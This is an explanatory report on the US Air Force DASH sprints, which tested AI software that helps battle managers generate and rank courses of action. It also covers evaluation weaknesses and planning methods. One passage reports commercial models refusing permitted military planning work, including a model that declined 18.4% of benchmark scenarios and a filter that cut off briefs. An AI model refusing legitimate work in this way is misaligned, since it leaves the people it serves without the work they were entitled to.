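# Air Force experiments with AI-generated courses of action for battle managers

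## Battle managers, courses of action and the 2025 sprints

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of experiments in which the United States Air Force tests whether software can help its battle managers choose and plan military actions. Battle managers are the officers and enlisted operators who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, from a control centre on the ground or from a radar aircraft. The Air Force ran three of these experiments, which it calls sprints, in Las Vegas in 2025, each lasting about two weeks. In each sprint, teams of programmers, most from private companies, wrote tools that recommended options to battle managers in a simulated battle, and the Air Force compared the results with those of crews who worked without the tools. Canadian personnel took part in the first and third sprints, and British personnel in the third.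 The Air Force reports large gains in speed and, for the third sprint, in the quality of the plans.

### What a battle manager decides

A battle manager directs the available forces based on a commander's orders and guidance and on reports from radars, aircraft and satellites. The battle manager does not set the aims of the operation and seldom fires a weapon. Much of the difficulty is the volume of work. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part in the second sprint, complains of the number of taskings (orders to deal with a particular target or problem) that arrive at once.

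Suppose that a radar aircraft detects a truck carrying anti-aircraft missiles, which has just stopped beside a road within range of a route that friendly tanker aircraft fly. Someone has to decide whether to destroy the truck, jam its radar for a few hours, or leave it alone and move the tankers. A village may be close by, and the rules of engagement, which set out when and against what targets forces may use weapons, may forbid a strike there. The truck will probably drive off soon, so each option is useful only for a limited time.

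If the answer is to act, the battle manager has to choose what to act with. The choice depends on the kind of target, which friendly forces are free and near enough, the weather and the danger to civilians. Planning how to act takes much of the work, because a single aircraft rarely does the job alone. Capt. Steven Mohan, another of the battle managers at the second sprint, told DefenseScoop that they typically need "this weapon on this airplane, plus another weapon on another airplane", with an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them. He added that finding all of that together is very slow.

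In military planning, an effector is anything that can produce a wanted effect, such as a weapon, a jammer or a cyber tool. People tend to choose the ones they know. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he thinks of the RC-135, a large reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The second sprint's simulation included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities, so a battle manager from an Air Force squadron had many unfamiliar effectors to consider.

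The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The commander's intent, a short statement of what the commander wants to achieve, gives those steps a purpose and leaves subordinates some freedom over the means. Jamming the missile truck is about as good as destroying it if the intent is to "keep the tanker route open until tomorrow night", but not if the intent is to "wear down the enemy's air defences".

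A course of action (COA) is a proposed sequence of actions, with the forces, timing and support it needs, that would achieve what the commander wants. It need not be an attack. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official release on the third sprint, gives examples such as long-range kill chains, the re-basing of aircraft, and problems in space, cyber operations and the use of the electromagnetic spectrum. A single target can also have several possible courses of action, and commanders explore many more than they carry out. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the sprints, uses the case of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each direction has its own risks and requires different support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance, a cyber operation or the suppression of air defences.

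### The organisations behind the sprints

The Pentagon's overall command and control project is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, a concept for linking the sensors and weapons of all the American services and their allies so that data passes quickly between them. Command and control is the military term for directing forces. The DAF Battle Network is the contribution of the Department of the Air Force, which comprises the Air Force and the Space Force. In AFCEA's *Illuminating the Department of the Air Force Battle Network*, Brig. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the officer responsible for acquiring the network, describes it as all the connected things command and control needs: sensors, fighters and satellites, the communication networks between them, and the computing that turns their data into information a person can use to make decisions.

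The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team led all three sprints. This staff group at Air Force headquarters works out what operators need from that network and passes the requirements to the people who buy software. The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, or ShOC-N, hosted the sprints. It is the battle laboratory of the 805th Combat Training Squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and it has an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. The Air Force Research Laboratory published the notices inviting companies to apply. One of its units, the 711th Human Performance Wing, gathered data on operators' performance in the second sprint, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

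### The Transformational Model

The subject of each sprint came from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, an Air Force model that breaks command and control into separate decisions. The Pentagon defines decision advantage as the ability to make better and faster decisions than an opponent.

The cross-functional team began the model in 2022 because it distrusted the software that industry was showing it. Officials said in FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* that those demonstrations relied on flawed or outdated ideas of how battle management works, so the software might only have helped commanders make bad decisions sooner. Air Force analysts who observed command and control in the Pacific and Europe could describe the process but could not tell whether it was any good. Col. Jonathan Zall, the model's main developer, therefore set out to define what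 any battle management organisation must do, regardless of how it works now. He objects to calling battle management an art, arguing in Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that the phrase ends a conversation to which science and technology could contribute.

The result is a list of 52 subfunctions. Each is a specific choice that someone makes during an operation, together with the information needed to make it. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the subfunctions fall under battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Thirteen belong to battle management.

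The number of areas varies between sources more than the number of subfunctions does. In the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024), an official described eight decision domains, with the operational environment ("planet earth and everything on it") as a ninth. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notices for the sprints mention only command, planning and battle management. Some of the variation may come from scope, since the model also covers sensing and intelligence. The thirteen battle management subfunctions, which are the part that matters for DASH, appear in both the earliest and the recent accounts.

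Their derivation is unusual. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), the notice for the first sprint, the Air Force deduces the thirteen from five assumptions about any battlefield:

- no two things are in identical states at the same time;
- forces are unevenly spread;
- the situation changes over time;
- information is incomplete and uncertain;
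- missions are difficult and resources limited.

The Air Force claims that wherever these assumptions hold, the thirteen subfunctions cover every decision that battle management requires. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumptions, but they are so general that they hardly require thirteen subfunctions rather than ten or twenty, and another analyst could start from them and divide the work differently. The developers have been fairly open about this. Brig. Gen. Jeff Valenzia, who led the team when it produced the model, told FedScoop that "we have to prove it still", and Zall told DefenseScoop in 2025 that he was not sure the model had yet transformed the Air Force's modernisation. He defends it as a theory that makes experiments possible.

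It also makes buying software easier. In its first request for industry comments, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *USAF posts TM-BM RFI*, the Air Force wanted a model that would give everyone the same definition of battle management and let the service judge products by how well they perform a named function. Cropsey says he can now ask companies for software that does one function in one setting, where before he could only invite them to send whatever they had. Ohlund says a company given a single decision to work on can design a tool for it within a week. If the approach succeeds, the Air Force hopes to supply the DAF Battle Network with microservices (small programs that each do one job and plug into a larger system) built separately for each subfunction.

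The sprints were for software that takes on part of the decision. The Research Laboratory distinguishes this from most existing command software, which collects, moves and displays information better than earlier systems did but leaves the decisions to people.

### From a target to a plan

The 2025 sprints covered three of the thirteen subfunctions. These three occur in sequence during a fight, and the missile truck example can illustrate all of them.

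"Perceive actionable entity" is the decision about whether something calls for action, and what kind. DefenseScoop describes it as determining whether an object of interest should become a target, but the Research Laboratory defines it more broadly. In its definition, the battle manager or the software works out which actions on an object are possible, desirable and permissible, calculates when each could happen, and flags any clash between the results that different people want. The object may be an enemy to investigate or attack, a pilot to rescue or a unit to resupply. The output is a stream of what the Air Force calls BattleEffects, each of which specifies an object, the change wanted in its state, the limits that apply and the time window. For the truck, a BattleEffect might require that its radar be unable to guide missiles from ten past two until four o'clock, with no explosives used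 near the village. This would conflict with another request if an intelligence unit wanted the radar left on so that it could record the signals.

"Match effectors" takes an effect of that kind and looks for ways to achieve it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), the notice for the second sprint, describes a search for the units, agencies, formations, platforms or weapon systems, singly or in prearranged packages, that "potentially can and may" achieve the effect. An option must therefore be both capable of achieving the effect and permitted. The output is a partially ordered set of matches, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. For example, a jamming aircraft already in the area may be better in every respect than an identical one still on the runway. A cyber tool might take longer than either but put no crew at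 risk, so the software need not rank it above or below them. The laboratory also asks for estimates of the ranking's uncertainty and for any gaps in the software's information. Air Force releases usually reduce the task to finding the best weapon to destroy a target, which leaves out most of the difficulty.

"Generate battle courses of action", the task for the third sprint, starts from a matched effect and effector and builds the rest of the plan around them. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's notice, the software has to determine which other effects must support the main one, then build a "web of events" containing the actions that the main effector needs and a position for every participant to end up in afterwards. If a jamming aircraft is used against the truck, for example, the plan may need fighters to protect the aircraft, a tanker to keep it on station, a time for each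 to arrive and a way home for all of them. The laboratory expected the software to produce more plans than anyone could compare by hand, and suggested presenting them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join more than two points. A single link could then connect the jammer, its escorts and the tanker at the moment when all of them have to be in place.

The Research Laboratory calls the subfunctions "distinct and orthogonal", meaning that no two overlap, but each of these three uses the output of the one before it. If someone misjudges how long the truck will stay, the aircraft can arrive at an empty road even if the matching and planning are flawless. Each sprint in 2025 dealt with one subfunction, and Ohlund described combining several microservices as something for future events.

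### The three sprints of 2025

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, the cross-functional team held its first software sprint at ShOC-N's Las Vegas facility from 9 to 13 September 2024. Participants used the model to generate battle courses of action, a subject the team took up again a year later in the third DASH sprint.

The dates of the DASH sprints have to be pieced together from several sources. The Research Laboratory tentatively scheduled the first for 31 March to 11 April 2025, and photographs in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) show it under way on 8 April. DefenseScoop places the second in July. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has published a photograph of that sprint taken on 29 July, but according to Henley's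 release of 23 September it finished "last month", so it evidently ran into August. Captions by the Air Force photographer Nesbitt (2025), in *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, show the third sprint in progress on 24 September. The Air Force did not publish its main account of that sprint until 5 January 2026, in a release by Henley, so the sprint is easy to mistake for a winter experiment.

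| Sprint | Dates | Subfunction | Software teams | Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 (planned for 31 March to 11 April) | Perceive actionable entity | 5 (4 from industry, 1 from ShOC-N) | United States, Canada |
| DASH 2 | July to August 2025 | Match effectors | 7 (6 from industry, 1 from ShOC-N) | United States (the official release names no allied personnel) |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | 7 (6 from industry, 1 from ShOC-N) | United States, Canada, United Kingdom |

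The six companies in the second sprint remain anonymous at the Air Force's request, so outsiders cannot link its results to particular products. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, the commander of ShOC-N, says the team kept the security classification low so that allies could join.

The series has continued into other parts of the model. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) lists "posture and sustain assets", another battle management subfunction, as the subject of a sprint planned for 13 to 23 July 2026. Companies were to supply software that finds gaps, weighs trade-offs and assesses counter-moves.

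## How a sprint is run and scored

Before the programmers in a 2025 sprint began writing their tools, the Air Force taught them one subfunction of the Transformational Model and let them watch battle managers make that decision without help. The organisers call the sprints experiments rather than tests. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, then ShOC-N's director of operations, says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that "in a test, people go in expecting to pass", while his staff hope to discover something new.

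### Choosing and teaching the companies

Companies could apply for the first sprint from 21 February to 7 March 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked for an abstract of up to five pages, including a short unclassified story in which a chain of events leads from knowledge about an object to a BattleEffect with a time window. The story showed whether the applicant understood the decision it was offering to automate. Each chosen company could send up to four people and kept the rights to its software.

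In May 2025 the Department of Defense published its *Broad Agency Announcement* (2025), a standing invitation open until May 2028. Each later sprint has its own request for proposals under the announcement. The Air Force Research Laboratory issued the request for the third sprint on 11 July, ten days before the second was due to start, and accepted proposals until 8 August.

Ohlund, the cross-functional team's director, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that staff picked the companies that seemed to have understood the problem best. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, says he was pleased that many of the second sprint's vendors returned for the third. Those companies already knew the staff, the model and how the simulation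 worked, so their experience may explain part of any improvement between sprints. The subfunction also changed each time. For both reasons, the three sets of results do not form a trend.

Before coding began, the cross-functional team held what Ohlund calls academic sessions on the model, its requirements and the outputs the software should produce. The companies decided how to get from the inputs to those outputs. The team was also testing the model itself, since one of its two hypotheses is that the model can serve as the government's reference architecture, a common template that every supplier builds to. But the model also defines the decision, the required output and, according to the Research Laboratory's notice, the measures of performance. A good score therefore shows that software can do the job as the model describes it, but not whether the model divides battle management in the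 right places.

### Two weeks in Las Vegas

The Research Laboratory's schedule for the first sprint gave teams six working days to write software. They were to attend the lessons and watch the first run on 31 March, program from 1 to 4 April, try their software in an optional scenario run on 7 April, and finish coding on 8 April, the day the final runs began. This is why an official could describe the first tools as "a week's worth of coding" while later announcements refer to two weeks.

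Some companies may have started with existing products. The notice promised that companies would keep their intellectual property, "including any changes made" during the event, which implies that some would bring existing products. A contracting website's automatic summary of the Air Force Research Laboratory's answers to companies says that they could. Ohlund also says that one purpose of the experiments is to find out what commercial, off-the-shelf tools can do.

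In the first run, battle managers worked through the scenario with the tools they use at their home stations. This gave the Air Force its baseline and let the programmers watch the work. Schultz says vendors used to pitch products that no battle manager had helped shape. At the sprints they could ask what a code name in the chat log meant, what someone had just said over the headset, or what each member of the crew did.

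During the coding period of the second sprint, companies repeatedly tried their software in 45-minute simulations, which the Air Force calls "vulnerabilities", or VULs. DefenseScoop reports that developers often sat beside the battle managers, and some ran the simulation themselves while airmen told them what to do. In these trials, some tools gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, and several teams struggled to combine the Air Force's data sources. One team said the government would get better software if it released its "data artifacts" with the request for proposals. The Air Force had reason to withhold the scenarios, since companies could have tailored their tools to them, but withholding the data formats as well probably used up coding time.

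At the end of the sprint, battle managers used the tools to fight in a simulation that Ohlund says kept them "saturated with a realistic workload". ShOC-N analysed the results and passed them to the cross-functional team and other Air Force leaders, who use them to write requirements for future software.

### What the baseline controls

In the first sprint, according to Henley's release, battle managers fought a scenario with only their existing tools and training. They later faced "similar but not identical" scenarios with the prototypes, and an assessment team compared their speed and accuracy in the two phases.

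The release implies that the same battle managers took part in both runs. If so, a difference in talent between two groups cannot explain the result. The scenario also changed, so nobody could save time by repeating answers from the first run.

However, the unaided run always came first, and the battle managers had more than a week to get used to the simulation before the final runs. Suppose a crew needed ten minutes for each problem at the start and, through practice alone, would have needed seven by the end. If the crew takes five minutes with the software, the software appears to halve the time, although it saved only two minutes out of seven. The order could also hide a benefit, because crews might be tired by the second week and had little time to learn tools that the developers were still changing.

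Experimenters often control for order effects by having half the participants use the new tool first. That is impossible in a sprint because the tools do not exist until the second week. The Air Force could have repeated the unaided run at the end, but no account of the 2025 sprints mentions a repeat.

Using new scenarios also makes the software's effect harder to measure. If the later scenario was easier, or had fewer awkward targets, the crews would have improved without any help from the software. Swapping the scenarios between crews, so that each scenario was run both with and without the tools, would have separated the effect of the software from that of the scenario. The Air Force has not said how it matched the scenarios for difficulty.

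The Air Force has not said how many battle managers took part or how many runs each completed. If a few crews shared up to seven tools, many of the measurements would come from the same small group of people, and one unusually quick crew could move the average considerably. The announcements contain no margins of error.

These weaknesses matter most where the differences are modest. The Air Force reports that in the second sprint, crews took minutes to produce options and software took under ten seconds. Practice does not explain a gap that large, so it is safe to conclude that software can produce options much faster than people. Claims about accuracy are less certain, because an easier scenario or one careless crew could account for a finding that software and people made about the same number of errors.

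The companies had also practised on scenarios that resembled the baseline, so the final runs show how the tools perform in a kind of battle their makers had prepared them for. An opponent who did something unfamiliar would be a harder test. ShOC-N wrote the scenarios, entered its own team and analysed the results. Finney, ShOC-N's commander, says the sprints do not rank vendors and are meant to prove that "the process was better". That gives ShOC-N much less reason to favour its own team, but it still has an interest in showing that its process works.

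Zall, the model's developer, acknowledged to DefenseScoop that "we're not professional scientists" but said they try to follow the scientific method. The sprints' design seems adequate for finding out what data a tool needs or whether software can do a task at all, but supporting Finney's claim that the process was better requires a stricter one.

### Speed, quantity and quality

The Research Laboratory's notice for the first sprint set out what the Air Force wanted to know about the human-machine team:

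- how many opportunities for a decision it recognised or missed;
- how fast it decided;
- how accurate its decisions were;
- how confident the human operator was in the result.

The Department of War names speed, quantity and quality as the measures for the second sprint. The public accounts never define them formally, and their meaning shifts between announcements.

Speed is the time from when a problem appears to when there is an answer, which may be a list of recommendations or a person's decision. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) is based on a calculation that software was 400 times faster in the second sprint. That figure compares the time per plan. Comparing the total waiting times gives 120.

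Quantity is the number of options produced, or sometimes the number of problems that received an answer. More options are useful if they differ in ways that matter to a commander. Several hundred routes for the same aircraft, each a few kilometres from the next, would raise the count but add little choice.

Quality is the proportion of options that are free of error or, in the Air Force's phrase for the third sprint, "viable and tactically valid". This report calls that proportion validity. It can fall while the number of good options rises. If a crew proposes three plans that all work, and software proposes ten of which seven work, the software has produced more than twice as many usable plans, but somebody has to catch the three bad ones. Validity also doesn't measure how many targets the crew or the software missed. The first notice included a question about missed opportunities that would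 have covered those, but the announcements for the second and third sprints give no figure for them.

### People alone, software alone, and people with software

The sprints could measure people working alone, software working alone, and people working with software. Comparing people with and without software shows whether the tool helps a crew, while comparing people alone with software alone shows how the tool performs before anyone reads, checks or chooses from its output. The announcements switch between the two comparisons, often within a sentence.

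Henley's release on the first sprint quotes Col. Christopher Cannon, then the leader of the cross-functional team, on four results. One is the fall in average decision time for people working with software. The other three describe the software's performance on its own: how many problems it answered, how many valid solutions it found and its error rate.

The Department of War describes the second sprint's final demonstrations as a comparison of human-only with human-machine performance, but the times and quantities it publishes are only for the machines. Claude's figures, as reported by The War Zone, also compare the algorithm with the operators. The closest thing to a result for people using the software is a remark by Carranza, one of the battle managers, that the whole process took about ten minutes in the baseline run and was much faster with the tools.

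| Sprint | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Used as the baseline | Problems answered, valid solutions, errors | Average decision time |
| DASH 2 | Time, number of options, errors | Time, number of options, errors | Operators' remarks |
| DASH 3 | Time, validity | Time, validity | Operators' remarks |

A commander would most want the missing numbers for people working with the software. A crew that receives ten options in eight seconds still has to read them, check them and pick one. If checking takes five minutes, the crew needs a little over five minutes, however fast the software runs. The Air Force must have had such times for the second sprint if it made the comparison it describes, but it has not released them.

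None of the accounts identifies who decided whether a plan was valid. Henley mentions only an "assessment team" for the first sprint, without naming its members. Henley's release on the third sprint reports validity for both people and machines but does not say whether the judges knew which plans were machine-made. If they knew, an evaluator who distrusted software might have looked harder for faults in its plans, and one who had spent two weeks helping to build it might have been lenient. Putting every plan into the same format and shuffling them would have been a simple precaution.

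### An unclassified battle with weather added by hand

ShOC-N's unclassified Las Vegas office, the Howard Hughes Operations Center, began as a software factory. Holding the sprints there makes it easier for companies and allies to take part.

An unclassified simulation is less realistic because armed forces keep secret much of what their weapons and sensors can do, so it has to use public or approximate figures. Evaluators can judge a plan valid for those figures, but they can't tell from the sprint whether it would work with the real ones. The organisers intend to move successful tools to classified networks later, where that question will arise again.

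The simulation also had gaps, and the best documented is weather. Finney told DefenseScoop that some tools had made inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. People consider weather without prompting, but the tools could use only the data they were given. Some of the errors in the earlier sprints were therefore caused partly by the experiment itself.

In the third sprint, staff added weather by hand through "white carding", in which the people running an exercise tell participants about an event the simulation cannot produce. For example, a crew might learn that an airfield has closed or that a flight will be late, and would then have to change its plan.

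Ohlund says in Henley's release that weather "wasn't a primary focus of this experiment", while SIGNAL Media, citing Finney, reports that it was a key focus. The two officials may have been thinking of different things, since Finney calls weather a dilemma that the crew has to discuss and work around, whereas Ohlund is talking about building weather data into the models. The crews could have had to deal with a lot of weather even if the software received almost no data about it. In that case, the validity scores would be weak evidence of whether the machines' plans would work in a storm. Henley does not explain whether the white cards reached the software.

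### Allied operators and the missing data

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that in the third sprint, the Canadian and British operators sat at the same positions as the Americans, and the organisers "rotated them through". The group included junior and experienced people.

Rotating crew members makes it less likely that the tools suit only one squadron's habits. It also complicates the comparison with the baseline, since a crew with different members may be faster or slower for that reason alone. The Air Force has not published results by nationality or experience. Its claim that the sprints showed the potential for allied forces to work together more easily therefore rests on participants' impressions, such as those of Capt. Dennis Williams, a Canadian who called the third sprint's scenario "coalition-led".

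The 711th Human Performance Wing was a partner in all three sprints. In the second, it gathered data on performance, workload and "teaming dynamics", meaning how the people and the software worked together. Unlike the announced figures, these data could show, for example, whether a tool reduced a battle manager's mental effort or replaced planning with checking. The Department of War gives no workload scores and says only that the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process".

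The wing does not appear to have published a paper, technical report or dataset on the sprints. A general web search finds only press coverage, but it can miss reports in specialised defence databases. According to the notice for the first sprint, the results would go to "government stakeholders"; it did not mention publication. The public information consists of releases, many from the public affairs office of the 505th Command and Control Wing, and interviews with the officers in charge. DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of the second sprint but did not have the scores.

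The 2026 experiments have so far added little to this record, although Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the Research Laboratory now has software that scores runs as they happen. In that release, Dr. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the laboratory's work on DASH, says that "our data and direct observations" show battle managers face the same mental challenges in every domain, but the release does not include the data. In July 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of a May experiment was still "ongoing".

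## How software generates and ranks courses of action

The companies that built tools for the DASH sprints are anonymous and have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how any one tool worked. Published research describes three broad approaches to generating and ranking courses of action. Optimisation searches a defined set of options for the one with the best score. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft plans from written orders and reports. Simulation tests a plan against a model of the enemy. Developers can combine these approaches, and the sprint tools may have used any of them.

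### From a tasking to a ranked list

The missile truck beside the road can illustrate the steps. The time is 1:40. As before, the tasking is to keep the truck's radar out of action from 2:10 until 4:00, and the commander's intent is to keep the tanker route open.

The software first has to turn this text into a list of tasks. The order states the time window but not that the jamming aircraft will need an escort, which a planner would infer. Military planners call these specified and implied tasks. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design proposal, suggests that a language model could extract both from the order. It calls for more precision at this stage than at any other, because a misread mission leads to flawed plans.

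The next step is to list the available forces. Suppose there are five aircraft: a jammer, a reconnaissance aircraft, and three fighters of the same type, A, B and C. There are also five tasks: jam the radar, watch the road, escort the jammer, guard the tankers and patrol to the north. Bombing the truck is already excluded because the rules of engagement forbid it. If each aircraft takes one task, there are five choices for the first task, four for the second and so on, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible assignments.

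The 120 assignments contain only 20 different patterns of aircraft type and task, because three of the fighters are the same type and can trade places in six ways.

The software then removes every assignment that breaks a constraint:

- Only the jammer can jam the radar, which leaves 24.
- Only the reconnaissance aircraft has the sensors to watch the road, which leaves 6.
- Fighter C lacks the fuel to stay with the jammer until four o'clock, which leaves 4.
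- The tankers need protection within ten minutes and C is 14 minutes away, which leaves 2.

To score the remaining two, the software might use the number of minutes each fighter needs to reach its task:

| Fighter | Escort the jammer | Guard the tankers | Patrol to the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 7 | 15 |
| C | Not enough fuel | 14 (too late) | 9 |

Fighter C has to take the patrol. If A escorts the jammer and B guards the tankers, the total is 6 + 7 + 9 = 22 minutes. If A and B swap, the total is 20 + 5 + 9 = 34 minutes. The first plan ranks higher because the fighters need 12 fewer minutes in total to get into place.

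However, adding up minutes implies a judgement that a minute's delay in reaching the tankers is no worse than a minute's delay in starting the patrol. The second plan gets a fighter to the tankers two minutes sooner, and it would rank first if a minute's delay there counted more than seven times as much as a minute's delay elsewhere. The commander's intent should determine these weights, because if a programmer sets them, the ranking reflects the programmer's priorities.

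### Optimisation and search

Optimisation software starts from a table like this one. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for such problems, finds the best assignment without checking every possibility. Ten aircraft can be assigned to ten tasks in 3,628,800 ways, but a computer can find the best one in a fraction of a second.

Sending the nearest aircraft can produce a worse plan. The shortest trip in the table is fighter A's five minutes to the tankers, but a planner who assigns it first must then send B on the 20-minute trip to the jammer, which results in the 34-minute plan.

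If the numbers are right, the algorithm will always find the best score. It also gives the same answer every time, and the software can report which constraint ruled out each rejected option. Park and colleagues say older rule-based planning systems have a similar advantage, because people can follow the systems' reasoning and check it against doctrine.

However, people must first write the scores and constraints, and the software does not account for anything they leave out. The earlier sprints lacked weather data, for example, and a better algorithm would not have fixed that.

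The Hungarian method also assumes that the value of each pairing does not depend on the others, but in practice it often does. A second missile fired at the same truck adds less than the first, and a jammer is worth more if its escort arrives on time. These interactions make the problem much harder, and in large cases the software may find a good plan but be unable to prove that it is the best.

The second-best and third-best courses of action are usually small variations on the best one, so a list of the top ten may contain ten versions of one idea. Developers can require each new option to differ from the earlier ones in some important way, such as using a different main effector, but deciding which differences are important takes military judgement.

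### Language models that draft plans

A language model produces text by predicting the likely next words from patterns in a very large body of writing. Its advantage is that it can work directly from orders, reports and chat messages, before anyone has organized the information into a table.

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) ran an early test at the US Army Research Laboratory, described in *COA-GPT*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, extracts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of all units with their positions. They instructed it to produce plans that were feasible within the time, space and resources available, acceptable in their balance of cost and risk against advantage, suitable for the objective, and distinguishable from one another. The last criterion was meant to prevent plans that were only slight variants of each other. The model wrote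 its own explanation of why each plan met the criteria, so these explanations don't prove that the plans did.

The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by bridge, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times.

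COA-GPT produced plans within seconds, whereas an earlier program had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training for this one scenario. The best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, but it lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs. The score is impressive because the expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start. However, most of the enemy units moved to fixed positions and defended them, which suits a plan that never changes.

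The plans also scored higher after human feedback. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two corrections every time. The second specified which bridge the scouts should take and how to divide most of the remaining force, so a person had supplied a good part of the final plan.

Models have improved greatly since then, but recent evaluations still find weaknesses in the first step, reading the situation. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the work a staff does before it drafts options. Each model received ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model then graded the brief against a checklist written by military planners. The best model met 62% of the requirements.

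The models did worse as the task moved from finding information to judging it. They met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer something that no document stated. About six in ten failures were omissions, which left no incorrect sentence for a reader to correct. The models were fairly good at identifying limits on what the force could do (72%) and poor at identifying what the commander would still need to know (31%).

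The planners did not write briefs themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. When four of the planners marked a sample of the models' briefs, they agreed only moderately. A battle manager's tasking is also shorter and more explicit than the documents a staff works from, and the models did best on explicit material. Park and colleagues are confident that current AI can generate all possible courses of action once it has data on routes, friendly forces and the enemy. The results of MA-Bench suggest that assembling an accurate picture from documents is harder than generating the options.

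Rules of engagement are a particular concern, because missing one can make a plan illegal. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31%. Compressing the smaller model to save memory reduced its compliance rate to 7.5%. Tactical quality scores also fell in difficult conditions, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.94 out of 1 in open country and 0.80 in cities.

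Three of the nine models also served as judges, which is a weakness, although they used checklists written by experts in military law. Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to detect that a rule applied. This is a good reason for developers to put rules of engagement in a separate program that checks every plan.

Commercial models also sometimes refuse military work. A refusal is easy to notice, but it leaves the battle manager without a plan. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4% of the WARBENCH scenarios. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 partway through nine of its briefs.

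### Hallucination and how developers limit it

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) defines hallucinations as plausible but factually incorrect statements by a language model. They arise because training rewards likely text, and a wrong fuel figure can look as likely as the right one. With such errors, a course of action might include a squadron that does not exist, list a missile at twice its real range or assign a tanker that is already on another mission.

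One countermeasure is to supply the model with checked facts and instruct it to rely on them, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Dantas and colleagues at a Brazilian research institute built such a system for air force image analysts who identify radars and other electronic equipment. The software cuts the official manuals into overlapping passages and stores each one with its document title and page number. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 passages closest in meaning, compares each with the question more carefully, and passes at most five to the model. The model must cite its sources so the analyst can look up the page.

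Retrieving a figure from a manual means the model no longer has to reconstruct it from its training. If the manual changes, the developers can replace the file without retraining the model. But the software may retrieve the wrong passage, the model may misread the right one, or the manual may be out of date.

The evidence from Brazil is encouraging but thin. On a ten-question test about the manual, the system got eight answers right, matching the human score. It took about 7 minutes, while the four analysts averaged 26.5. The published comparison is with people, so it does not measure how many errors retrieval prevented. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a related study in which three fighter pilots rated answers drawn from an air combat manual. The average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, and the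 main weakness was the relevance of the passages the software retrieved.

Course-of-action software can also use a stricter check, because much of a plan consists of items in a database, such as each aircraft's identification number, position and fuel state. A simple program can reject any plan that uses an unlisted number or sends one aircraft to two places at once. Such checks also catch human errors. In the sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich gave their model, the order for an aviation unit carries an infantry unit's identification number.

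These checks cannot detect omissions or a bad plan that uses real aircraft. The Air Force reported no hallucinations in the third DASH sprint, for which one vendor had reformatted its briefing data, but a plan without invented facts can still be poor.

### Testing plans against an opponent

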